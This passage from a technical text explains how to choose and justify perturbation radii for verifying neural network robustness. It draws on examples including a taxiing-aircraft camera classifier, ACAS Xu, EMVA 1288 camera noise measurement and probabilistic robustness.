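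The encoding depends on where the noise enters. If an amplifier multiplies the sensor noise along with the signal, the image is g·(x₀ + e), which is not linear because it contains g·e, the product of two unknowns. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, had this problem with contrast, which multiplies each pixel's distance from a fixed mean value. They combined noise with brightness, which they modelled as adding the same amount to every pixel, but tested contrast on its own. If g is at most 1.1 and each residual in e is at most η in size, their product is at most 1.1η. Replacing the product with a new residual that has this limit makes the set linear again, though slightly larger.

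Their network is an Airbus prototype that sorts objects seen from a taxiing aircraft into aircraft, vehicles, people and "negative", meaning no object. It classifies 85.3% of test images correctly. They tested noise radii up to 0.2 and brightness shifts up to 0.5 around each correctly classified image. Because a proof at one pair of radii also holds for any smaller pair, they could deduce 59% of the results without running the verifier. With two radii, the achieved radius of an image is a boundary between the pairs that pass and the pairs that fail, rather than a single number.

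Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast, which they find somewhat reassuring because outdoor light is hard to predict. Part of the difference follows from the shapes of the perturbation sets. An L∞ ball of radius 0.1 includes adding 0.1 to every pixel, so at equal radii a network can never be more robust to noise than to brightness. Whether noise is the greater danger on a real taxiway depends on how large each disturbance gets there.

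### Camera movement

Small camera movements can change pixel values a great deal. Suppose the painted line has a value of 200 and the asphalt a value of 80. If the image shifts sideways by one pixel, the values along one edge of the line rise by 120 and those along the other edge fall by 120. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that people barely notice such a shift, although for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms. An L∞ ball of radius 120 would contain the shifted image, but a radius of 60 already allows a perturbation that erases the line by giving it and the asphalt the same value of 140.

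The set should therefore be a range of movements. Whole-pixel shifts are finite in number, so engineers can run the network on every shifted image without a verifier. Rotation angles are continuous, so no grid of tests can cover them all. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that a network may pass at 30° and at 30.00009° and still fail at an angle in between. Pixel values do not change in proportion to the angle, so the extra layer for rotation is more complicated than the one for gain, but the verifier still has only one parameter to split.

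MetaRoom, the indoor robot benchmark with very small radii, instead converts the camera movement into a lower and an upper bound for each pixel. This works with any tool, but it ignores how pixels change together, so the resulting box also contains images that no camera movement would produce. For larger movements, such boxes would soon include images with the vanished line.

The team also has to check that each perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged. If the camera turns slightly on its bracket, its image may closely match one taken from an aircraft in another position, and no network can tell the two apart from the image alone. The resulting position error belongs in the error budget in metres, alongside the network's ordinary error, not in the perturbation set.

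### Sets learned from data

Raindrops on a lens and half-cleared snowfall have no convenient formula, so Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the perturbation set from examples of disturbed images. They train a conditional variational autoencoder, a model that compresses the difference between an original image and its disturbed version into a short list of numbers, called a code, and rebuilds the disturbed image from the original and the code. The perturbation set for an original contains every image the model can produce from that original using codes within a chosen range. Wong and Kolter use such sets for common image corruptions and changes in lighting.

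A verifier can handle the result because the generating model is itself a network. Kaulen and colleagues list a benchmark that joins such a model to a handwritten-digit classifier. The model slants the digit, and the verifier checks a ball of codes around the average distortion for that image. The combined network has 792 inputs, of which 784 are fixed pixel values, leaving 8 for the code.

A second benchmark in the same competition applies the idea to a taxiing aircraft. Its generator creates a camera image from the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two code values between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the environment. An engineer can check the ranges of distance and heading against an airport map. The code values have no physical unit, so justifying their range would require showing that real images taken at the airport on different days correspond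 to codes inside it.

The proof covers the images the model generates, which may differ from images of real weather. If the training images contain no wet taxiways, the set probably contains none either. Wong and Kolter define properties that measure how well a learned set fits perturbed data. A team could apply such a measure to held-out recordings and add the remaining mismatch as a residual e, as with the brightness gain.

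### Text

Text is discrete, so a sentence cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. Networks that classify text usually take as input an embedding, a list of numbers that another model computes from the sentence. An L∞ ball around an embedding is easy to define, but nobody can say which sentences a radius of 0.05 includes.

The safeNLP benchmark therefore builds the set from sentences. One of its two datasets contains questions in which a user may be asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other contains medical queries. The benchmark alters each sentence by changing characters and words, and uses a language model to rephrase it. It embeds all the versions as lists of 30 numbers and draws the smallest box that contains them, with a separate width in each direction. The verifier checks whether the network assigns every point in the box to the right class. The altered sentences determine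 the size of the box, so nobody chooses ε. An assessor would have to judge whether those sentences resemble what users type.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call the mismatch between regions of numbers and the meanings of sentences the embedding gap. They consider the ideal region to be the convex hull of the embedded sentences, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Computing a hull in many dimensions takes a lot of computation, so researchers use boxes, which can be much too large. Suppose three paraphrases have the two-number embeddings (0.2, 0.1), (0.4, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.5). These points lie on a diagonal line, but the smallest upright box around them is a square with sides of 0.4, and a sentence with another meaning may lie in its empty corner at (0.2, 0.5). A box turned by 45 degrees would fit the line closely. *ANTONIO* (2023), a paper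 on the tool that Casadio and colleagues use to generate such benchmarks, lists rotation among its refinements, along with clustering the sentences and reducing the number of dimensions. Rotation is linear, so it too can go into an extra first layer.

### New inputs are not small perturbations

Surrounding every training image with a large ball is not a workable way to cover untested inputs. In MNIST experiments by Geng and colleagues, the verified neighbourhoods of training images contained none of the test images. Even the two most similar images of the same digit are clearly more than 0.05 apart in L∞, and 0.05 was the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. A ball large enough to reach a new image would also contain misclassified images. Two people's handwriting differs in where the ink is, and a set that limits the change in each pixel has the wrong shape to capture that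 difference.

Geng and colleagues instead define the set by which of the network's units are active (outputting a nonzero value). For each digit, they record which units are active on at least 99% of its training images and which are inactive on at least 99%. These units form the digit's activation pattern, and the remaining units may be either active or inactive. The perturbation set contains every input that produces the pattern, however far it is from any training image.

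For the digit 1, the verifier Marabou proved that the network never mislabels an input with the pattern, and 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%) have it. For the other digits, between 71% and 82% of the test images follow their digit's pattern. The 99% threshold involves the same kind of trade-off as a radius. When the researchers raised it to 100%, fewer units qualified and 1,124 of the images of a 1 fitted the pattern, but the set then contained counterexamples.

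*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same difference on ACAS Xu. Verified boxes around three reference points covered 4.23% of the region where the right advice in one type of encounter is "weak left". A pattern learned from the whole region, with unnecessary units removed, covered 32.43%. Such proofs are not yet feasible for very large networks.

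An activation pattern cannot replace a required radius, because it comes from the network under test. Retraining changes the pattern, and measuring a camera or an airfield cannot show whether a disturbed image will still produce it. Activation patterns are better suited to a check during operation that flags any input without a verified pattern, although for the digit 1 this check would also flag about one ordinary image in six.

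### Deliberate attackers

Research on attacks usually assumes an adversary who is given a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues found this assumption in well over fifty papers on defences. They looked for a real system whose attacker would need an invisible change, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match can crop or refilm it, because their viewers don't mind. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down.

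They also attacked the MNIST network of Madry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its L∞ radius of 0.3. They changed only background pixels, far enough from the ink that people could still read every digit, and the network failed on all the images. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked. It took a median of six attempts and required no knowledge of the network. An L∞ ball large enough to contain the altered backgrounds would also contain images of other digits, so no choice of ε would have fixed this specification.

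An attacker may not need a perturbation. The CIFAR-10 network trained for a radius of 8/255 mislabels 43% of unperturbed photographs, so anyone free to submit such photographs would soon make it fail. Robust training that lowers accuracy this much is worthwhile only if attackers appear often enough. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a more robust network was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

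Some critics of norm balls also defend their use. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 critique, argues there that work on small perturbations is useful basic research. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Madry, concede that norm balls match real threats poorly and that passing a norm-ball test does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. But they argue that failing the test almost certainly implies failure under realistic attacks, which would make passing it a necessary condition for robustness. They also value worst-case analysis where there is no attacker, because a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs.

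The argument that a network must pass a norm-ball test holds when the real set of changes contains the ball, or something close to it. An attacker who can edit the image file can make every change in the ball and many others, so a failure inside the ball is a real failure. A passing cloud can't make every change in the ball, so a failure there may never occur in practice. The three-input network, for example, fails at an L∞ radius of 0.09 but withstands every combination of gain and residual that the box was meant to cover. For natural disturbances, a failed norm-ball test is a reason to examine the counterexample, and to reject the network only if the counterexample is plausible.

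A radius meant to cover an attacker's changes requires a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues define as assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. Gilmer and colleagues add that the threat model should specify whether the attacker chooses the starting image and should be motivated by at least one real system. A coverage probability has little meaning here, because an attacker picks the worst case on purpose. In the taxiing aircraft example, someone could paint a false centreline on the pavement, and no limit on pixel changes describes that attack.

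A numerical radius is justified when something forces the attacker to keep each change small. Suppose the camera sends every image to the network over one link and a compressed copy over another. A monitor rejects the frame if any pixel differs between the two by more than 8 grey levels. An attacker who controls only the first link can move a pixel up to 8 levels from its compressed value without triggering a rejection. If compression changes pixels by up to 3 levels, the tampered pixel can be up to 11 levels from the original, so the L∞ radius must be 11. The radius has to increase if the team loosens the monitor or compresses the copy more heavily.

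## Measuring the radius from sensors and operating data

The specification for the taxiing aircraft has an output tolerance, a coverage probability and a choice of shapes for the perturbation set, but it still lacks the size of that set. The size depends on the camera, the software between the camera and the network, and the light at the airfield, all of which a team can measure. The work has five steps:

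1. Collect the sensor's data sheet and calibration records, and take repeated readings of a scene that does not change.
2. Separate errors that vary from reading to reading from errors that stay the same.
3. Calculate what each error becomes after preprocessing, at the point where the values enter the network.
4. Use the coverage probability to choose a bound for each error that varies.
5. Add the bounds.

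The network plays no part in these steps, so the result is a required radius.

### Random and systematic errors

Sensor readings can contain random error, which changes from one reading to the next, and systematic error, which stays the same. Suppose a camera photographs a grey panel 1,000 times, and one pixel's readings average 143, with a random error whose standard deviation is 2 grey levels. A calibrated light meter shows that the correct value is 140, so the systematic error is 3. Taking more photographs makes the average more precise but does not remove the systematic error. Repeated readings cannot replace calibration records, because they would not reveal this error without the light meter.

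Many sensors have both kinds of error. Stroeve, Blom and colleagues (2019), in *Development of a Collision Avoidance Validation and Evaluation Tool (CAVEAT)*, simulate both in the measured distance between two aircraft. Each simulated encounter gets one constant error, drawn at random at the start, plus a jitter whose value at each moment depends partly on the one before.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 cameras across a fleet is badly miscalibrated. Then 99.99% of the fleet's frames still fall inside the perturbation set, but none do on the aircraft with the bad camera. The team therefore has to limit systematic errors for every camera, for example by checking each one before installation. It can then reserve the allowance of 1 frame in 10,000 for errors that vary from frame to frame.

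### Camera noise and EMVA 1288

Light reaches a pixel as separate photons, which release electrons in the sensor. The number of electrons fluctuates even under constant light, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average. Brighter pixels therefore have more noise in absolute terms but less relative to their signal. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons on average fluctuates by about 100, or 1%, while one that collects 100 fluctuates by about 10, or 10%.

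EMVA (2021), the European Machine Vision Association, builds its Standard 1288 for measuring cameras on this model. Let y be the average grey value above the value the camera returns in the dark, K the number of grey levels per electron, and σ_d the noise of the electronics in electrons. Then

variance = K²σ_d² + 1/12 + K·y.

The 1/12 is the variance of rounding to whole grey levels. Only the last term depends on brightness, so the variance rises in a straight line. For an invented camera with K = 0.025 and a constant part of 0.5, the formula gives these values:

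| Average grey value | Variance | Standard deviation | Share of the grey value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| 80 | 2.5 | 1.58 | 2.0% |
| 140 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.4% |
| 200 | 5.5 | 2.35 | 1.2% |

EMVA finds K and the constant part with the photon transfer method. The camera faces an even light source and takes two images at each of at least 50 exposure levels, from dark to the maximum grey value. Subtracting one image from the other cancels the fixed differences in brightness between pixels. The variance of the resulting image is twice the noise variance, because both images contribute noise. The engineer plots half of that variance against the average grey value and fits a line up to 70% of saturation. The slope is K, and the intercept is the constant part. One pair of images from a one-megapixel camera determines the noise variance to within about 0.14%.

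The fixed differences between pixels need a separate measurement. The EMVA method is to average many images until the random noise is negligible, then measure the remaining variation. If the nominal image comes from the camera on the aircraft, it has the same fixed pattern as the operating images, so the pattern does not affect the radius. If it comes from another camera of the same model, the patterns differ and the team has to add the difference to the radius.

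A data sheet may not describe the camera as the aircraft uses it. EMVA lets the manufacturer publish typical values, values for one unit or guaranteed values, as long as the data sheet states which. A typical value is not a bound, because many units may be worse. The standard also calls for measuring at the lowest practical amplification. If the invented camera quadruples its amplification K at dusk, the model predicts noise of 4.6 grey levels at a value of 140, more than double the 2.0 in the table. The team should repeat the measurement at the amplification and temperatures that occur in service.

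The linear model also requires raw data, in which each pixel's noise is independent of its neighbours'. Noise reduction, sharpening and debayering (filling in the two colours that each pixel of a colour sensor does not record) break this condition. *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras* reports that the simple model no longer suffices for a growing number of cameras. EMVA therefore publishes a second version of the standard that needs neither raw data nor a linear response. Wiley Industry News' *Transformation of EMVA 1288 into ISO 24942* (2025) reports that an ISO working group was turning the standard into an international one in June 2025.

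### Carrying errors through the preprocessing

The invented aircraft's camera delivers 32,768 greyscale pixels, and the software averages each block of 16 by 16 pixels into one of the network's 128 values. An average is a weighted sum, y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with every weight equal to 1/n. Independent random errors with standard deviation σ combine to

σ√(w₁² + … + wₙ²), which is σ/√n for an average.

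If all the pixels share an error b, their weighted sum has an error of b(w₁ + … + wₙ), which equals b for an average. Averaging 256 pixels reduces independent noise of 2 grey levels per pixel to 2/√256 = 0.125, but leaves a shared offset of 3 grey levels and an exposure error of 10% unchanged.

The brightest block is half painted line, at 200, and half asphalt, at 80, so its mean value is 140. Its pixel variances average (5.5 + 2.5)/2 = 4.0, so a noise standard deviation of 2 grey levels per pixel is correct for this block and slightly too large for the darker ones.

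The calculation overstates the benefit of averaging if the errors are not independent. Suppose noise reduction in the camera leaves every group of four pixels with the same error of 2 grey levels. Each block then contains only 64 independent errors, and the noise of its average is 0.25 instead of 0.125. To check for this, the team can record a fixed scene thousands of times and measure the noise directly at the network's input. It should record the averages before the software rounds them, because noise of 0.125 rarely changes a rounded value.

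Other processing steps change the size of exposure errors. Many cameras apply a gamma curve, which stores dark tones in finer steps. With an exponent of 1/2.2, 10% more light raises a stored value of 140 to 146, while a 10% error in the stored value raises it to 154. The team has to know whether its "10%" refers to light or to the stored value.

A published taxiing network also has 128 inputs, but each is a different kind of average. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) divided a greyscale image of 128 by 256 pixels into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and averaged only the 16 brightest pixels in each block. They then shifted all 128 averages so that their mean was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes a similar reduction,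 from colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to 8 by 16 greyscale values, as a simplification to keep verification tractable.

Picking the brightest pixels also picks those with the largest upward noise. In an evenly lit block with a noise of 2, the 16 brightest pixels average about 3.9 grey levels above the true brightness. This average fluctuates by about 0.28, compared with 0.125 for the full average. Shifting the blocks to a common mean removes most of the 3.9-level bias, because the bias is similar in all blocks. A single pixel stuck at white is a bigger problem. In a block with a value of 140, it raises the full average by (255 − 140)/256, or less than half a grey level, but it raises the average of the brightest 16 by about 7.

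### From a noise level to a bound

A Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution describes most sensor noise well, but it has no maximum, so the noise has some chance of exceeding any limit. The team has to choose an acceptable probability and look up the matching quantile, the value that the noise exceeds with that probability.

The allowance of 1 frame in 10,000 applies to the whole frame, and a frame is outside the box if any one of its values is. A simple rule divides the allowed exceedance by the number of inputs n and finds the multiplier z for which

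P(|error| > z·σ) = 0.0001/n for each input.

The rule is safe whether or not the errors are independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. It is too cautious if the errors are strongly linked. For example, if all 128 errors were always equal, the multiplier for a single input would be enough.

| Number of inputs | Allowed exceedance per input | Multiplier z |
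|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.89 |
| 128 | 1 in 1.28 million | 4.94 |
| 32,768 | 1 in 328 million | 5.93 |

The multiplier grows slowly because Gaussian noise values quickly become rarer as they get larger, so averaging helps mainly by reducing σ. A network that took all 32,768 pixels directly would need a noise bound of 5.93 × 2 = 11.9 grey levels, compared with 4.94 × 0.125 = 0.62 for the averaged values.

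Real noise can have more extreme values than Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation. The team can check this by recording 30,000 frames of a fixed scene, which contain 3.84 million values. If the noise were Gaussian, about three values would fall beyond 4.94 standard deviations. If thirty values fall beyond that point, the multiplier is too small.

Exposure errors depend on weather and equipment, so the team cannot calculate the quantile from a formula and needs operating data. If about 30,000 independent frames all stay within a proposed limit, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the limit covers at least 99.99% of frames, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The camera records that many frames in 50 minutes, but frames taken under the same cloud are not independent, and 50 minutes on one afternoon may contain only a handful of independent lighting conditions. The recordings therefore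 have to cover many days, seasons and times of day.

The L2 norm of the noise is the square root of the sum of the n squared errors. Each squared error averages σ², so the sum is close to nσ² and the norm is close to σ√n. For the 128 averaged values, the norm is about 0.125 × √128 = 1.41 grey levels, and an L2 ball of radius 1.75 contains the noise in 99.99% of frames. The box that allows ±0.62 on each value has corners 7.0 grey levels from the centre.

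### The taxiing aircraft's radius

The team considers three sources of error. The pixel noise is 2 grey levels. The software rounds each average to a whole grey level, which changes it by at most 0.5. The exposure error is at most 10%, because a check discards any frame in which the brightness of a small reference panel differs from its expected value by more than that.

| Source | Size at the network's input | Bound in grey levels |
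|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Standard deviation 2/16 = 0.125, times 4.94 | 0.62 |
| Rounding | Half a grey level | 0.50 |
| Exposure | 10% of the largest value, 140 | 14.00 |
| Sum | | 15.12 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the required radius is 15.12/255 = 0.059.

Exposure error accounts for 93% of the radius. Halving that error would reduce the radius to 8.12 grey levels, but halving the camera noise would reduce it only to 14.81, so buying a quieter camera would gain almost nothing. Changing the multiplier also has little effect, since allowing 1 exceedance in 100,000 frames instead of 1 in 10,000 raises the multiplier to 5.37 but adds only 0.05 grey levels to the radius.

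Julian and colleagues' last preprocessing step, which shifts each image to a fixed mean, would have a far larger effect. If every value in the image rises by 10%, so does the mean, and the shift removes that part of the change, leaving only 10% of each value's distance from the mean. In an image that averages 100, a value of 140 would change by 4 grey levels instead of 14. The team would have to recalculate the radius after such a change in preprocessing, because the radius applies to the new network inputs.

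The sum is valid however the errors combine. The root of the sum of squares would give 14.02, but it assumes that large errors rarely coincide. If there is a steady exposure error of 10%, every frame has the largest error from that source. The two results are so close that the assumption isn't worth justifying.

Because the panel check enforces the exposure limit, the whole allowance of 1 frame in 10,000 can be assigned to noise. Without such a check, the team would have to split the allowance between noise and exposure. An even split would raise the noise multiplier only from 4.94 to 5.07, but the team would also need about 60,000 independent recorded frames to show that the exposure error exceeds its limit in at most 1 frame in 20,000.

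A box of 15.12 on every value is also wider than necessary for darker values. An asphalt value of 80 changes by at most 8 from exposure, and by at most 9.12 in total. A set with a gain of up to 10% and a residual of up to 1.12 fits the same measurements more tightly. The residual could also represent noise in generated images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) proves that, for such images, a taxiing controller keeps the aircraft on the runway, but it leaves combining them with noise to future work.

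The figure of 15.12 holds only if the nominal images are nearly free of noise, which the team can achieve by averaging 100 frames of a stationary scene before rounding. If each nominal image were a single frame, it would have noise of its own. The difference between two such frames has a standard deviation of 0.125 × √2 = 0.18, so the noise bound would rise to 0.87. The figure also covers only the three sources in the table. Haze, glare and a dirty lens each need their own measurement, or a monitor that stops the aircraft when it detects them.

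Once the team has fixed the radius, the camera's error has to stay within it. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) proposes using a perturbation bound as an interface between two design teams. The network's designers assume a maximum sensor error, and the sensor's designers must guarantee it. For the taxiing aircraft, the limits of 10% on exposure and 2 grey levels on noise become maintenance requirements, and a camera that exceeds either one needs replacing.

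### A sensor with few inputs

A collision-avoidance network such as ACAS Xu has five inputs instead of 128, including the distance and bearing (direction) to the other aircraft. *Unmanned Aircraft System Sense and Avoid Integrity and Continuity* includes a sensor whose distance error has a standard deviation of 100 feet. If the bearing error has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, the multiplier for two inputs and an allowance of 1 in 10,000 is 4.06, so the bounds are 406 feet and 0.41 degrees.

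If the scaling maps 60,000 feet and a full circle each to 1, these bounds become 0.0068 and 0.0011. A single L∞ radius would have to be 0.0068 to cover both, which lets the bearing vary by 2.4 degrees, or 24 standard deviations. A separate width for each input avoids this. Katz and colleagues' radius of 0.018 lets the bearing vary by 6.5 degrees, which is ample for this sensor but would cover only about 3.2 standard deviations if the bearing error had a standard deviation of 2 degrees.

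The bounds apply only to inputs that come straight from the sensor. Other inputs, such as speeds, may be calculated from successive readings. A constant error cancels in that calculation, but jitter doesn't. If two distance readings a second apart have independent errors of 100 feet, the speed calculated from them has an error of 141 feet per second, or 84 knots. Real systems reduce this error by averaging over more readings.

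Bearing causes the same difficulty. According to *TCAS*, which describes an earlier collision-avoidance system, errors in the bearing rate cause large errors in the predicted horizontal miss distance. Two readings a second apart, each with an error of 0.1 degrees, give a rate error of 0.14 degrees per second. At 30,000 feet that looks like 74 feet per second of sideways motion, or 2,200 feet over 30 seconds. An error this large can hide a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

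Published figures for sensor accuracy can disagree. Stroeve, Blom and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems*, compared the international civil aviation rules with the equipment standards. The aviation rules assume normally distributed distance and bearing errors with fixed standard deviations, while the equipment standards make them depend on the type of transponder (the radio that answers queries from other aircraft). The rules also assume larger altitude errors than the standards do. A team that takes a figure from either source has to check that the figure describes the equipment on its own aircraft.

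In Stroeve and colleagues' simulations, sensor errors and pilot variability mainly affected the rare, extreme miss distances and the probability of a near collision. The average miss distance also sometimes differed from the error-free result. A radius based on the typical error would leave out the rare cases that matter most for safety.

### Radii from measured noise, and radii without it

In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020), Wong, Schneider and colleagues at Bosch and Carnegie Mellon University trained a small network to estimate how much fuel an engine received. Its inputs are a series of readings from one sensor and a single reading from another, all scaled from 0 to 1. They set the perturbation radius at 1% for each reading from the first sensor and 0.1% for the reading from the second, based on the noise they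 had observed.

The two widths have no stated coverage probability, so an assessor could not tell whether 1% is a typical error or one that the sensor almost never exceeds. Even so, they reflect a tenfold difference between the sensors that a single radius would not have captured.

Wong and colleagues then measured the network's average relative error on 1,000 test cases without perturbations, with random perturbations from the set, and with the worst perturbation an attack could find in the set. They also used an exact solver to calculate the true worst case.

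| Training | No perturbation | Random | Worst found | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.61% | 8.76% | 43.88% | 45.63% |
| With random noise | 6.79% | 7.86% | 33.38% | 35.07% |
| For provable robustness | 10.78% | 10.89% | 16.40% | 16.51% |

Random noise raised the standard network's error by about a third, and the worst pattern raised it almost sevenfold. The provably robust network was about four percentage points less accurate on clean readings. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on whether the sensors could ever produce something like the worst pattern. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the engine may never meet it, but value the proof as a guaranteed performance limit.

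Researchers without sensor measurements usually try a range of radii. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues gradually increased the lidar noise for a simulated parking car. At medium noise levels, the car sometimes chose actions that risked a collision, in 11% of cases for one scenario. As the noise rose further, it more often stayed still, which the researchers consider safe.

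The experiment's noise levels are in the network's scaled units, which run from −1 to 1. If that scale represented distances from 0 to 100 metres, a noise level of 0.6 would mean an error of 30 metres. A lidar with errors that large would be broken, so a requirement for normal operation would specify a far lower noise level. The experiment is useful for finding the level at which the agent's behaviour changes.

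Kessler and colleagues also chose radii without reference to a sensor, testing their gliding drone with values from 0.00001 to 0.01 in scaled units. The inputs needed scaling because they cover very different ranges. A radius of 0.01 allows a change of 0.41 in the drone's position, which ranges from 0.48 to 41.7, but only 0.0086 radians, or half a degree, in its pitch. As with ACAS Xu, real sensor errors need not be in that proportion.

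### Patterns that noise almost never produces

The box is derived from the fuel sensor's real noise, but it lets every value reach its limit at once, so the worst pattern inside it isn't necessarily a likely one.

The taxiing aircraft's noise shows how unlikely this is. The probability that one averaged value exceeds even half its bound of 0.62 in a given direction is about 0.7%. If the noise is independent, the probability that all 128 do so, each in its given direction, is less than 1 in 10²⁷⁷. A verifier looking for counterexamples tests such patterns first, because they change the network's output the most.

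Julian and colleagues' stress test has this problem in its likelihood calculation. They used a verifier to find the pattern within a given radius that changed the steering command most, and searched for the most probable sequence of such patterns that would drive the aircraft off the taxiway. Their formula bases a pattern's likelihood only on its largest pixel change, so a pattern designed to mislead the network gets the same likelihood as random noise of that size. The most likely failure under this formula is useful for finding the network's weaknesses but not for estimating how often noise would cause that failure.

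Systematic errors, which repeated readings of one scene will not reveal, can also produce harmful patterns. For example, a loose connection could shift every reading in a long series from one sensor in the same direction. The box includes that pattern, although it is practically impossible under a model of independent noise. Anyone who dismisses a counterexample as unrealistic has to consider such faults first.

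### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness replaces the requirement that every input in the set give an acceptable output with a limit on how often the output may be unacceptable:

P(|F(x) − F(x₀)| ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − p, for x drawn from the measured distribution around x₀.

The three-input network from the first section shows the difference. Its margin is 0.3 at the nominal input and changes by 3, −2 and 1 per unit change in the three inputs. Suppose each input has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. For 99.99% coverage, the multiplier is 4.15, so the box radius is 0.083. The network is robust only up to a radius of 0.05, so it fails the box specification.

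The margin has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √(9 + 4 + 1) = 0.075, so it reaches zero only if it changes by about 4.0 standard deviations in the harmful direction. The probability of this is about 3 in 100,000, which is below the allowed 1 in 10,000, so the network passes the probabilistic specification under the same noise.

A network with many layers has no such simple formula, and the simplest method is to draw noise samples from the measured distribution and run the network on each one. If none of 30,000 samples causes a failure, the team can claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Each run takes little compute, but showing that the rate is below 1 in a billion takes 3 billion samples per nominal input. *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (2020) tests methods that direct more samples to rare cases, on a problem related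 to noise in an ACAS Xu sensor reading.

Other tools calculate guaranteed limits instead of estimates. They divide the input region into pieces and try to prove for each piece that all its outputs are acceptable or that none are. The total probability of the pieces proven acceptable is a lower limit on the probability of an acceptable output, and 1 minus the total probability of the pieces proven unacceptable is an upper limit. If these totals are 0.9997 and 0.0001, the true value lies between 0.9997 and 0.9999. To narrow the gap, the tool divides the undecided pieces again.

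These calculations have become much faster for small problems. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) reports an average of 21 seconds per problem on an ACAS Xu network, where an earlier tool took 33 minutes on better hardware. Only two of the five inputs varied, by up to 5% of their range, around 25 randomly chosen points. To get a failure rate in flight, a team would have to replace the 5% with its own sensor's distribution and the random points with real encounters.

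Larger problems remain hard. The taxiing network has 128 inputs, while ACAS Xu has 5. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) compares three tools on an ACAS Xu safety property, and one of them, a branch-and-bound method, ran out of time on every network. All three were set to discard regions smaller than 10⁻⁵. If that size is a probability, ten such regions could use up the whole allowance of 1 in 10,000, so a team would have to count the discarded regions as failures.

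Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a quick measure that needs no access to the network's internals. It suggests a high-probability upper limit on the mean squared error for a given amount of noise. Mean squared error may be the wrong quantity, though, because an average can hide rare large errors. An estimate that is wrong by 3 metres in 1 frame out of 100 has the same mean squared error as one that is always wrong by 0.3 metres, but only the first could cause the aircraft to leave the taxiway.

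Probabilistic robustness allows harmful inputs inside the set, so it is unsuitable against attackers. The result also depends on the whole distribution, including its extremes and the correlations between errors. In the three-input example, if the first and third inputs always fell together when the second rose, the margin's standard deviation would be 0.02 × 6 = 0.12 and the failure rate would be roughly 6 in 1,000, about 200 times the original rate, even though each input's own noise would be unchanged. A proof over a box holds for any distribution inside the box, so a team only has to justify the box's limits.

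Treating a lasting error as random is a further risk. If the probability is an average over all exposure errors, a network that fails whenever the exposure is 10% too low can still pass, provided such frames are rare, even if they all fall in one taxi run. The team can avoid this by keeping the worst case for exposure and using probability only for noise:

for every gain g from 0.9 to 1.1, P(|F(g·x₀ + e) − F(x₀)| ≤ 1.2 m) ≥ 0.9999,

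where e is the random noise, with rounding included. For the taxiing aircraft this is hardly easier to meet than the gain-and-residual set, because noise contributes only 0.62 of the 15.12 grey levels. The fuel sensor has more to gain, since random noise and the worst pattern gave errors of 8.76% and 43.88% there, provided that its noise really is random from one reading to the next.

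## Checking that the radius is not too large

The radius of 15.12 grey levels covers the disturbances measured for the taxiing aircraft's camera, but it may still be too large. If it exceeds the upper limit, beyond which the correct output may change, a network that keeps its output constant is wrong for some inputs in the set. A verifier does not detect this, because it checks whether the output stays the same without checking whether that output is still correct.

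### What the upper limit means

For a classifier, the upper limit differs from input to input. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define it for an input x with correct label y as

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖Δ‖ for which O(x + Δ) is a label other than y.

Here Δ is the change to the input, and O is an oracle, an ideal judge who always knows the correct label. In experiments, a group of people serves as the oracle. The oracle may answer that an input has no label, as with a smear that nobody can read as a digit, and the formula excludes such inputs. A safety team usually should not ignore them, because a specification that requires the label 3 for an unreadable smear would require the network to guess.

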